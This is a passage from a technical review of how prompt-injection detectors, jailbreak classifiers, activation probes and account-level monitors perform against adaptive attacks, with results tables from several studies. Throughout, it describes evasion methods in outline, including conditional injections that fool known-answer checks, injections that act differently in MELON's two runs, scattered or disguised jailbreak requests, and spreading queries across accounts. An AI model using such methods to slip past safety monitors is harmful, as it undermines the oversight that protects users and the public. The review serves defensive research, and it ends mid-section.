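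| Detector | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed | Adaptive search succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
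| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

Prompt Guard and Model Armor made little difference even against the fixed attack, so adapting the attack could not weaken them much further. PIGuard blocked the fixed attack completely but let the adaptive attack through in 71% of scenarios. It was still the most resistant of the four, but an agent protected by PIGuard completed about half as many ordinary tasks, which is consistent with its many false alarms in the static tests. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would remain as resistant if its threshold were set to give an acceptable false-positive rate.

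A low attack success rate may have nothing to do with the detector. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so any detector paired with that model would have looked perfect. When no detector was used, the adaptive search succeeded against the same model in 75% of scenarios.

Most successful injections against these classifiers contained no threats and no order to ignore the user. They read like routine office notes, such as a reminder about a required step, so a classifier that flagged them would also flag many real notes. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks.

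These results cannot be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so jailbreak defences, agent defences and defences for simple text tasks were tested on different benchmarks, and they warn that the figures are not comparable across defences. The table uses the same benchmark throughout, but even there they left out some of the attacks on Protect AI, because the detector had wrongly flagged the secret that the attacker wanted as an attack and removed it.

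### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, but were not told whether a defence was in place. On 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%.

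The comparison somewhat favours the human participants, because it counts a scenario as beaten if anyone beat it, and up to several hundred people tried, whereas the search had a single run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

Individual submissions usually failed. Against MELON, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions worked, depending on the model. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was 11.1% without MELON and 0.4% with it, a substantial reduction for an attacker who gets only one try. On several models, submissions succeeded more often with Prompt Guard than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 9.3% without it and 23.8% with it. Prompt Guard is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried. These rates are too noisy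 to measure a detector's benefit, but they do show that people can succeed in every scenario even when each attempt has a very low chance of working.

### Detectors that rely on a secret

A classifier is vulnerable because the attacker can find out what it responds to, so some detectors include something the attacker is not supposed to know.

In known-answer detection, the second model's small task is typically to repeat a random string and ignore the rest. The string, or key, changes and stays with the defender. If g is the second model, s(k) the instruction containing the key k, and x the text under suspicion, the detector accepts x when

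$$g(s(k)\,\Vert\,x) = k$$

where ‖ means that one text follows the other. The method turns the model's susceptibility to injection into an alarm.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, found that this basic version wrongly flagged up to 10% of harmless texts and missed up to 21% of the injections that a program had optimised. Their improvement sounds perverse at first. They trained the second model to be more easily diverted, so that fewer injections would leave the key intact. They framed the training as a contest, which in outline is

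$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{z}\;L(\theta, z)$$

where θ stands for the detector's weights, z for the injected text, and L for a loss that is high when the injection passes the check and still diverts the application's own model. Nobody can solve this exactly, so the training alternates. It improves the injections against the current detector, then updates the detector on those injections and on clean texts, and repeats.

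Liu and colleagues reported that DataSentinel had a false-positive rate close to zero and missed at most 7% of attacks. They also tested adaptive attacks more carefully than most researchers do. Their attacker knows the weights of both models and the wording of the check, and lacks only the key. DataSentinel held up against three adaptive attacks they designed, with one exception. They acknowledge that it is less effective when the injected task is the same as the application's task. For example, a spammer might word a post so that a spam filter still classifies it, but gives the wrong answer.

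*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can evade this check without learning the key. The second model has to process the key and the attacker's text in the same context window, so an injection can make its instructions conditional on what else is in the window. The second model then returns the key during the check, and the application's model carries out the attack afterwards. The detection rate fell to as little as 1.5%, and the injected task succeeded in up to 88% of cases. The attack needed neither the models' weights nor automated optimisation.

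DataSentinel's special training made the problem worse, because a model trained to follow injected instructions more readily also follows conditional ones more reliably. The adversarial training evidently never produced a conditional injection, so the detector was not trained to catch them.

Nasr and colleagues defeated DataSentinel in a different way. They gave the application one of two tasks, judging the sentiment of a text or deciding whether it was spam, and used reinforcement learning to find text that made it do the other. The attack evaded the detector in every case, and the application did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The successful text redefined the assigned task so that its answers were those of the other task, which is close to the exception that Liu and colleagues had admitted.

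That attack's early attempts scored poorly, but its score jumped once it had a few partial successes to build on. A test with a budget too small to reach the jump would have counted as a success for the detector.

*MELON* (2025) describes a detector that compares two runs of an agent. In the ordinary run, the agent works on the user's request. In the masked run, the same model gets the same tool results, but the user's request is replaced with a neutral one that normally needs no tools. The detector keeps a list of the tool calls from the masked run and raises an alarm if a call in the ordinary run is similar enough to one on the list. If the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, the instruction to send it probably came from the tool results.

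MELON stopped every fixed attack on three of the four models that Nasr and colleagues used. On the fourth, Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed attack succeeded in 23% of scenarios. The adaptive search reached 76% on that model without information about MELON, because some injections happened to work only in the ordinary run. When the search also had a description of the method, it soon produced injections that behaved differently in the two runs and reached 95%. MELON depends on an injection having the same effect in both runs, just as known-answer detection depends on it having the same effect during the check and after it.

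### Following a prompt through the model's layers

Attackers can easily reword a text, but they might find it harder to control what happens inside the model. Until recently, the evidence for this was poor. Attention Tracker, which monitors the model's attention, missed 69% of attacks on one static benchmark. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jia and colleagues raised the miss rate to 100% by changing only the characters that separate the injection from the surrounding text.

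Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested four more detectors that examine activations or gradients. They gave the attacker full access and used a standard gradient attack with an added penalty for being detected. With thresholds set to flag about 5% of harmless prompts, the four detectors caught between 0% and 28% of the attacks on Llama 2 7B, and none on Vicuna 7B. Most of these detectors examine only one layer or a few chosen layers, so an attacker can make a prompt look harmless at those layers without changing the rest of the computation.

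Their own detector, MTK, follows the prompt through every layer. It starts from a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, none of them jailbreaks, and stores the activations at the last token of each prompt, layer by layer. When a new prompt arrives, the detector ranks all 1,600 references at each layer by their distance from it and notes how far down the list the nearest harmless one comes. In symbols, the rank at layer ℓ is

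$$r_\ell = \min\{\,k : \text{the } k\text{-th closest reference at layer } \ell \text{ is harmless}\,\}$$

The rank is 1 if the closest reference is harmless, and 41 if 40 malicious references are closer than any harmless one. In practice, MTK averages over the ten nearest harmless references to reduce noise. The ranks for all layers form the prompt's trajectory. A standard anomaly detector trained only on harmless trajectories then flags unusual ones.

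The reasoning is that a harmless prompt should stay close to other harmless prompts at every depth. A jailbreak starts from a malicious request, so it should resemble malicious prompts at some depths, but it must end up near harmless ones for the model to comply. Across ten existing jailbreak attacks and four models, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.94. These attacks were not adapted to the detector, and the collection of harmful requests they came from also supplied part of the malicious reference bank.

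For the adaptive test, Zhang and colleagues again gave the attacker full access. A tiny change to a prompt usually leaves its ranks unchanged, so a gradient attack can't use them to work out which changes would help. They therefore replaced the ranks with three substitute objectives that pull the prompt's activations towards the harmless references. One of these, which they call the strongest, also pushes the activations away from the malicious references. The results below are for the setting where it jailbroke the model most often.

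| | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Model jailbroken | 72% | 88% |
| Attacks detected by MTK | 76% | 85% |
| Jailbroken and undetected | 17% | 13% |
| Jailbroken and undetected, average of the four older detectors | 60% | 88% |

This is a real improvement under the same kind of attack. The full results on Llama 2 show that evasion was difficult because changes that made a prompt look harmless to the detector also tended to make it fail as a jailbreak. When the attacker put most of the weight on avoiding detection, one of the substitutes brought MTK's detection rate down to 29%, but the model was jailbroken only 21% of the time.

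These results should still be read with caution, for several reasons. The substitutes are guesses at what would fool a detector that gives no gradient, and Carlini and Wagner found that a poor choice in this situation makes the defence look stronger than it is. The study did not include automated search or human attackers, neither of which needs gradients. The models are small and several years old. An attacker with a 17% chance of success per attempt would have a 61% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. If one input in a thousand were an attack, as in the earlier example, only about 2% of the inputs MTK flagged would be attacks, based on its figures on Vicuna.

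### Whether real attackers are this strong

Nasr and colleagues did not limit the attacker's computing budget because they wanted to test whether a defence works, not how much computing it takes to break. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on rented hardware offers no real security. They still consider detectors useful because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. PIGuard's results support this, as it blocked every fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro and raised the median number of queries needed for a first success from 13 to 46.

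Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, accept the need for adaptive tests but argue that an attacker with full knowledge and heavy computation is a valuable worst case, not a realistic or repeatable benchmark. Their own attacker does not know which defence is in place and learns only how often an injection worked. A language model reviews the results and rewrites the injection, for six rounds in all.

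Even this attacker got past PIGuard, which stopped all of the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o mini but let 28% of the adapted ones succeed. With Protect AI's detector, the success rate rose from 7% to 15%. When the agent ran the more resistant Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4.6% of the adapted attacks succeeded against PIGuard. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap with other attacks that learn from outcomes. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across several defences rose from 22% to 42%, and it reached as much as 50% against some of them, including PIGuard and MELON.

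The strength of the attacker matters, but the two experiments also used different models and tasks. With PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 28% of cases against GPT-4o mini, down from 52% without a defence, and in 71% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro, down from 100%. These are relative reductions of 47% and 29%. Overall, PIGuard stops a minority of adapted attacks and causes many ordinary tasks to fail.

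The budget is probably the weaker part of the objection. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 queries, but the successful searches against the four text classifiers on Gemini 2.5 Pro typically needed between 21 and 46, which a patient person could do by hand. Feedback is a better argument, since a company need not reveal its detector's scores, and dozens of failed attempts against a live system might attract attention. These protections are weaker for a detector anyone can download, such as PIGuard, because the attacker can practise on a private copy and send only the finished text.

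Attacks also succeed more often when the user leaves more of the task open. Ma and colleagues found that adapted injections beat PIGuard in 17% of cases when the user spelled out the whole task, but in 54% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. In the second case, the injection can be just another task in the document.

### Limits on actions instead of detection

Some researchers conclude that a defence should not have to recognise the attack. Ordinary software outside the model can check each action before it happens and refuse any that the task does not require, even if the attack has misled the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that even a thoroughly compromised model cannot send a secret over a network connection that the system does not provide. On this view, the results for the twelve defences are evidence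 against detectors and safeguards inside the model, but not against these external controls.

Progent checks every tool call against rules about which tools and arguments the task permits. CaMeL plans the agent's steps from the user's request before the agent processes any outside text, then tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. Their developers reported that, on AgentDojo, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% and CaMeL stopped every attack of the kind it covers. The agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL, compared with 84% without it. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their study because most of the study's attacks would certainly have failed against them. They add that these systems suit only some tasks.

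In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues warned that this confidence rests mostly on tests with static attacks, which had also made the twelve defences look strong. They write in the abstract that all of these systems have had only static tests, but in the body of the paper they note that Progent's developers had tried adaptive attacks on their own system, with success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

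Narisetty and colleagues then ran a small adaptive test of Progent. A language model writes and updates Progent's rules, so they designed an injection to get that model to permit the attacker's action. On an agent using Qwen2.5 7B, the standard attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6%. They suggest that disguising the action as routine made the agent less likely to follow the injection, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and each task took about fifteen times as many calls to a language model. The team describes the result as preliminary and works for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this principle.

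*AutoDojo* provides a broader test, with four such systems and several models. Its attacker reached a 7.7% success rate against Progent on GPT-4o mini. On the same model, the rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, which uses a language model at run time to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models. Ma and colleagues found that adaptation was generally more effective against defences with a learned component. Some of them also developed ROPE, one of the systems that did well, and six rounds of rewriting is a mild test. Still, these controls resisted the same attacker better than the text classifiers did.

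Checks on actions also do not stop a jailbreak, where the harm is in the text of the answer, or an injection that makes a summary misleading. The CaMeL paper demonstrates ways to leak information through side channels, such as whether an error occurs. Some tasks also require the agent to act on a stranger's text. For example, a rule that lets the recruiter's system approve an honest candidate also lets it approve one who hid an instruction in the CV.

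## Red-team trials of classifiers that watch the model's answers

A detector that reads only prompts has to predict how the model will respond. If a jailbreak gets past it, the prohibited content still has to appear in the answer, where a second classifier can look for it. The attacker then needs a prompt that passes the first check and produces an answer that passes the second while remaining useful.

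Models produce answers one token at a time, so a classifier can check an answer while the model is still writing it. The classifier scores each new batch of tokens together with the text before it, and the application cuts the answer off if the score crosses a threshold. Some harmful text may reach the user before that happens. Waiting for the complete answer would give the classifier more evidence, but it would delay the response for every user.

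### Training data written from rules

The best-documented example is Constitutional Classifiers, built by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes the "constitution" as a list of principles defining what content the system should and shouldn't allow. Here the principles concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model writes examples of permitted and forbidden prompts and answers, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. The permitted examples matter as much as the forbidden ones because a question about storing bleach safely shares much of its vocabulary with a question about poison gas. If the policy changes, the developers can edit the principles and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

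The 2025 system had one classifier that checked prompts and another that saw only the model's answers. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack it. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and held more than 300,000 chats with the guarded model. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a subject. Another team's jailbreak was borderline universal, and the other two teams needed several separate ones. Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because anyone trying to build a weapon would need many answers.

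*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system also added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of requests in live traffic, which limited where Anthropic could use it.

### Judging the prompt and the answer together

Further testing at Anthropic found two kinds of attack that exploit the separation between the prompt and answer classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters fragments of a forbidden request through harmless material and has the model reassemble them. The prompt classifier does not flag the fragments. In output obfuscation, the user gets the model to answer in disguised language, such as metaphors or substitute names, which the answer classifier may be unable to interpret without the prompt.

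These tricks also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 as it answered four-option, graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, where guessing would give 25%. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore receive poor instructions. But the two attacks reduced accuracy by very different amounts, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find others that weaken the model less.

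Cunningham and colleagues' remedy is an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt alone, then rescores the conversation as the answer grows. A disguised answer is much easier to recognise as harmful when read with the prompt that explains the disguise, and a scattered request is easier to recognise once the model starts to put the pieces together. The change needed no new training method. They took their existing prompt classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the answer as well. The system reuses its computations on earlier text, so each new batch of tokens adds little work. Even so, it needed about 50% more computation than the two older classifiers, because a larger model now had to process the answers.

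### Cheaper screening with a cascade and a probe

A classifier cascade reduces this compute by running a small first-stage model on every exchange and a better second-stage model only on suspicious ones. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because flagging an exchange sends it to the second stage instead of triggering a refusal. In Anthropic's cascade, the first-stage model was about a third the size of the second and escalated roughly 10% of traffic. The cascade used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier, although much of that saving came from a newer second-stage model that by itself needed only a third as much compute.

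An activation probe makes the first stage cheaper still. The guarded model computes its activations anyway in order to answer, so the probe only has to multiply them by a set of learned weights and add up the results. At token t, its estimate of the chance that the exchange is harmful is

$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

where ψ_t is the list of activations at that token, W and b are the numbers learned in training, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a fairly large open model, against about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had already found that such a probe could match a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model at virtually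 no extra cost.

One token with an unusually high score could cut off a harmless answer. The designers therefore average the raw scores, before σ is applied, over a sliding window of M tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(W^{\top}\psi_{t-k}+b\right)$$

A window of about 16 tokens worked best. Suppose one token scores 10 and the 15 before it each score −4. The high token alone would give a harm estimate above 99.99%, but the average is about −3.1, which gives 4%. Sixteen consecutive tokens scoring 3 would give 95%. Averaging therefore makes the probe respond to sustained evidence rather than isolated spikes. In live use, Anthropic replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

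The training labels cause a different problem. Each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. Two answers might open with the same paragraph on the history of the chemical industry, after which only one turns to forbidden instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the training error at each token by

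$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

where τ controls how strongly the training concentrates on the highest scores. Low-scoring tokens then count for almost nothing, so the probe can rate the opening paragraph as harmless without penalty. In an entirely harmless exchange, the highest score gets most of the weight, so a confident false alarm is heavily penalised.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The version that read every layer of the model missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that used fewer layers did worse. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's worked better than combining two separate classifiers, apparently because the probe and the classifier made different mistakes. But the recordings are a static test set. The probe also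 flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

The production system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 combines these parts. The probe monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. In a month-long trial on live traffic that began in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal.

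Some of the flagged requests may be real attacks, so the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. Most prompt-injection detectors had far higher rates in static tests. Their task is harder in one respect, because harmless documents are full of instructions, while few honest users ask for anything close to weapons instructions.

Google had more trouble with probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalize to some conditions of live use, especially very long inputs.

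### What the red-teamers found

For each version of its system, Anthropic gave outside red-teamers eight target questions about weapons and access to the guarded model. Language models graded every answer against a list of key details taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half that model's score. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on at least six of the eight questions.

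| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Attacks that answered all eight | Live traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 | 0.036% | 28% |
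| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

These trials are much harder than a static test because people with money at stake could revise their attacks for weeks. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000. The person who found the one serious attack on the production system estimated that it took them about 30 hours.

The counts are too small to rank the newer systems. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and there would be one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest system's rate. This pooled result is stronger evidence of a real improvement than any single row, but it assumes that a query meant the same thing in every trial.

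The cascade's results are probably not directly comparable with those of the earlier trial, because Anthropic changed the conditions. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions and grading lists to practise on. It also raised the top reward, paid more for attacks that worked on every question and less for narrower ones, and stopped charging credits for queries. The practice material should help attackers, while free queries may encourage careless attempts that make the rate per thousand queries look better. The totals don't show which effect was larger.

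The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the oldest system to Opus 4 for the next two and Sonnet 4.5 for the last. Cunningham and colleagues consider this a minor issue because earlier work found that the classifiers matter more than the model they guard. Participants in the production trial spent about 1,700 hours and averaged nearly two queries a minute. They evidently sent many of these by script, so the number of queries is a poor measure of human effort.

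Most of the drop in refusals came before the exchange classifier, the cascade and the probe were added. The paper's main comparison is between a refusal rate of 0.38% for the 2025 system and 0.05% for the production system, but Anthropic's later rebuild of the older design already had a rate of only 0.073%. The clearest benefit of the three additions is the reduction in compute.

According to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks of the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Some expert testers also have more information than bounty hunters do. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with American and British government testers, who had direct access to the classifiers' scores, whereas an ordinary attacker sees only that an answer stopped.

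A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak is now weak evidence that a well-equipped attacker couldn't find one, because automated red-teaming can outperform the best human entries. An October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compared an automated system with the best entries from that year's bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated system won in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The update doesn't give absolute scores, so the comparison doesn't show how much dangerous detail the classifiers let through.

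Classifiers also fail when they are switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in coverage from May 2025 to April 2026, which no red-team trial of the classifier itself would have revealed. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks.

### Patterns across queries and accounts

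In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack's only feedback was whether the system had blocked each attempt. The institute doubts that better classifiers alone can solve the problem, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

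The search took about 660,000 queries against one system and 800,000 against the other. A classifier that scores each exchange separately treats the last query like the first, even if it has already blocked the same account thousands of times. The test accounts were exempt from bans, but the institute notes that repeated flags would probably have gotten a standard account banned.

Counting flags per account separates attackers from most other users. If a system wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, an honest user who sends 1,000 will get 0.5 flags on average. If flags occur at random, the chance of getting five or more is about one in 6,000. An attacker probing the classifier's boundary would trigger hundreds. False flags are not quite random, since a toxicologist will trigger more than a novelist, so a high count is a better reason to investigate an account than to ban it automatically.

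Attackers can respond by opening more accounts. If they spread 660,000 queries over 66,000 accounts, each account sends only ten, and counting queries per account becomes useless. The provider then has to link the accounts by other means, such as shared payment details, devices or network addresses, or similarities between the queries. Providers also need to link accounts in distillation campaigns.

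A patient misuser might send few queries and never trigger a flag. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, studied users who divide a harmful project into parts that each look ordinary and request them in separate sessions. Their detector starts from a list of components, written by experts, for each kind of attack. A phishing attack, for example, might need a form that captures passwords, a deceptive email and instructions for hosting a website. For each session, a language model examines only the assistant's output and marks every component it contains with a 1 and the others with a 0. The detector combines a user's n sessions as

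$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n$$

where v_j is the row of marks for session j and ∨ means that a component counts as present if it appeared in any session. An alarm follows when the user has collected a set fraction of the components for some attack. Harmless sessions in between can't dilute the evidence, because a 1 never turns back into a 0.

On 336 scenarios, judging sessions separately caught 44.6% of attacks, and Magnet caught 75.0%. Another method, which picked out each user's 20 most suspicious messages and judged them together, caught 72.0%. The two methods that pooled evidence differed more when Isak and Dressman repeated the messages from one attack session many times. At 25 copies, the other method's detection rate fell from 59% to 43% because duplicates filled its 20 places, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

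Most of the gain came from pooling a user's sessions, and Magnet's method of pooling them added a little more. Both methods would be less impressive in live use. If half of the scenarios were attacks, Magnet's reported scores imply that it wrongly flagged 3–4% of harmless users. At that rate, with one attacker per thousand users, only about 2% of the users it flagged would be attackers.

The permanent inventory could make this worse, since an honest web developer may eventually build login forms, mailing tools and everything else on the phishing list. Isak and Dressman tested only two kinds of harm and assumed that the attacker uses one account and doesn't adapt. They also acknowledge that their expert-written lists, like malware signatures, miss new kinds of attack.

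Anthropic's roadmap sets a goal of building a system by January 2027 that can investigate such patterns with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyber attacks on some of its products.

### Activation monitoring for cyber misuse

Cybersecurity is harder for a classifier than weapons because defenders and intruders often make the same requests. A request to scan a network, for example, may come from the company that owns it. Evidence of an attack can also build up slowly over a session in which an agent runs dozens of commands.

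Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for this setting on Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI. Unlike Anthropic's probe, it has a memory, made up of 128 numbers that summarise the conversation so far. A small network updates these numbers at each token, so the score depends on earlier messages as well as the current one. The probe has about 350,000 weights and reads the activations at one layer.

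The labels are also finer. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as a single request or action, and labelled each chunk harmful or harmless after working through a series of policy questions. The training set contained more than a million labelled chunks. The aim was a probe that flags a harmful request and withdraws the flag if the model refuses.

Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with general-purpose chat models acting as text monitors. They set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set. The results below are for the probe and the Kimi K3 monitor, which caught a larger number of harmful chunks than any other text monitor.

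| | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe's big lead is in locating harm within a conversation. At this setting, the two monitors are almost equal at detecting whether a conversation contains any harm. With thresholds strict enough to flag only 1% of harmless validation conversations, the probe also leads on whole conversations, by 80% to 65%. Location matters if the system must stop a particular action and let the rest of the work continue. However, the probe raised its first alarm after the first harmful chunk in 795 of 2,828 harmful conversations, and raised no alarm in another 168.

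The comparison favours the probe in that it was trained on labels from the same elaborate procedure that graded the test, while each text monitor had a single prompt and one call per chunk. When false alarms had to be rare, the text monitors did better than the probe on isolated requests, which differ from the long sessions in the probe's training data.

False alarms depended heavily on the type of traffic, as they did for prompt-injection detectors. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, about a tenth of its false-alarm rate in the main test. Kimi K3, scoring each session as a whole, flagged 0.03%. The probe has the advantage of being able to run continuously. It reduced the model's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users when it had an extra graphics processor to itself, and by 4.8% when it shared one with the model.

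The study also tested the probe on adaptive attacks, though they were not adapted to the probe itself. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, had used an automated agent to attack Beam's original safeguards. Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks and counted how many the probe flagged by the end of the answer. The attack success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when flagged attacks no longer counted as successes. The agent had originally succeeded at least once on 77 of 88 harmful goals, and at least one success went unflagged on 16 of them.

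The agent never received any response from the probe, so it had no chance to learn how to avoid it. Anthropic's bounties, despite their uneven conditions, are better evidence on the central question of how well detection works against someone who knows about the detector.

### Searching answers for known secrets

Some harmful answers are much easier to define. If a shop's assistant has next month's discount code in its system prompt, ordinary software can search every reply for that code and block any that contains it.

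Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested this with a chatbot whose system prompt held three secrets, including an access token. A second language model wrote ten attacks per round, examined the replies and revised its best attempts for up to 500 rounds. Defences that told the chatbot to protect the secrets all suffered a near-complete leak within 277 rounds. Screening the incoming text failed first, at round 39. The exact-match filter, which blocked any reply containing pieces of the system prompt, leaked nothing in what Deep and colleagues count as 15,000 attacks. (They describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.)

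The filter's task is easier than that of a classifier for weapons advice, because the defender knows the forbidden text in advance. The classifier has to recognise dangerous knowledge in any wording, while the filter only compares characters. Because it doesn't interpret language, persuasive wording can't sway it. False alarms on a long random token should be extremely rare, since harmless replies would not normally contain it. Blocking ordinary phrases from the system prompt is more likely to cause false alarms, and Deep and colleagues do not report how many harmless replies their filter stopped.

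The perfect score shows that the filter reliably stopped verbatim leaks, but not how often an attacker could have obtained the secret in another form. The experiment counted a leak only when a reply contained a secret, the chatbot's name or a run of words copied from the system prompt, and the filter searched for the same kind of match. A reply that disguised the secret would have passed the filter and also counted as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both checks miss encoded and paraphrased leaks. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

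Even in the shop, the filter's failure to catch paraphrases is a serious weakness. It would block the discount code itself but not a reply revealing that prices will drop by a fifth on the first of March. It also can't stop an attacker from inferring information from the pattern of refusals, a method that worked against other defences in the experiment. Deep and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep secrets out of the prompt where possible. The shop could store the code in its payment system and let the assistant check only whether a code typed by a customer is valid.

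## Experiments on screening fine-tuning data, settings and jobs

In the red-team trials of answer classifiers, attackers could only prompt the model. A customer of a fine-tuning API can also change the model, and might train it to answer in a form that the classifiers don't recognise. But the provider can inspect more than conversations, because it receives the training data, runs the training on its own machines, and can compare the model before and after training.

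### The stages of a fine-tuning job

To tune a model on its customer emails, the bookshop from the earlier example uploads a file of conversations, each with a customer's message and a good reply. It chooses a few settings, such as the number of epochs (complete passes through the file), or accepts the defaults. The provider then trains the model and hosts the result.

The provider can look for an attack in the uploaded file, the settings, the measurements from training, the finished model, and how the customer uses it. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) wrote that they believed the most common defences in early 2025 included filters that check each training example separately and filters that do the same for each conversation with the finished model. OpenAI's API, for instance, rejected a file if too many of its examples broke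 the company's usage policies.

### Filters on single examples

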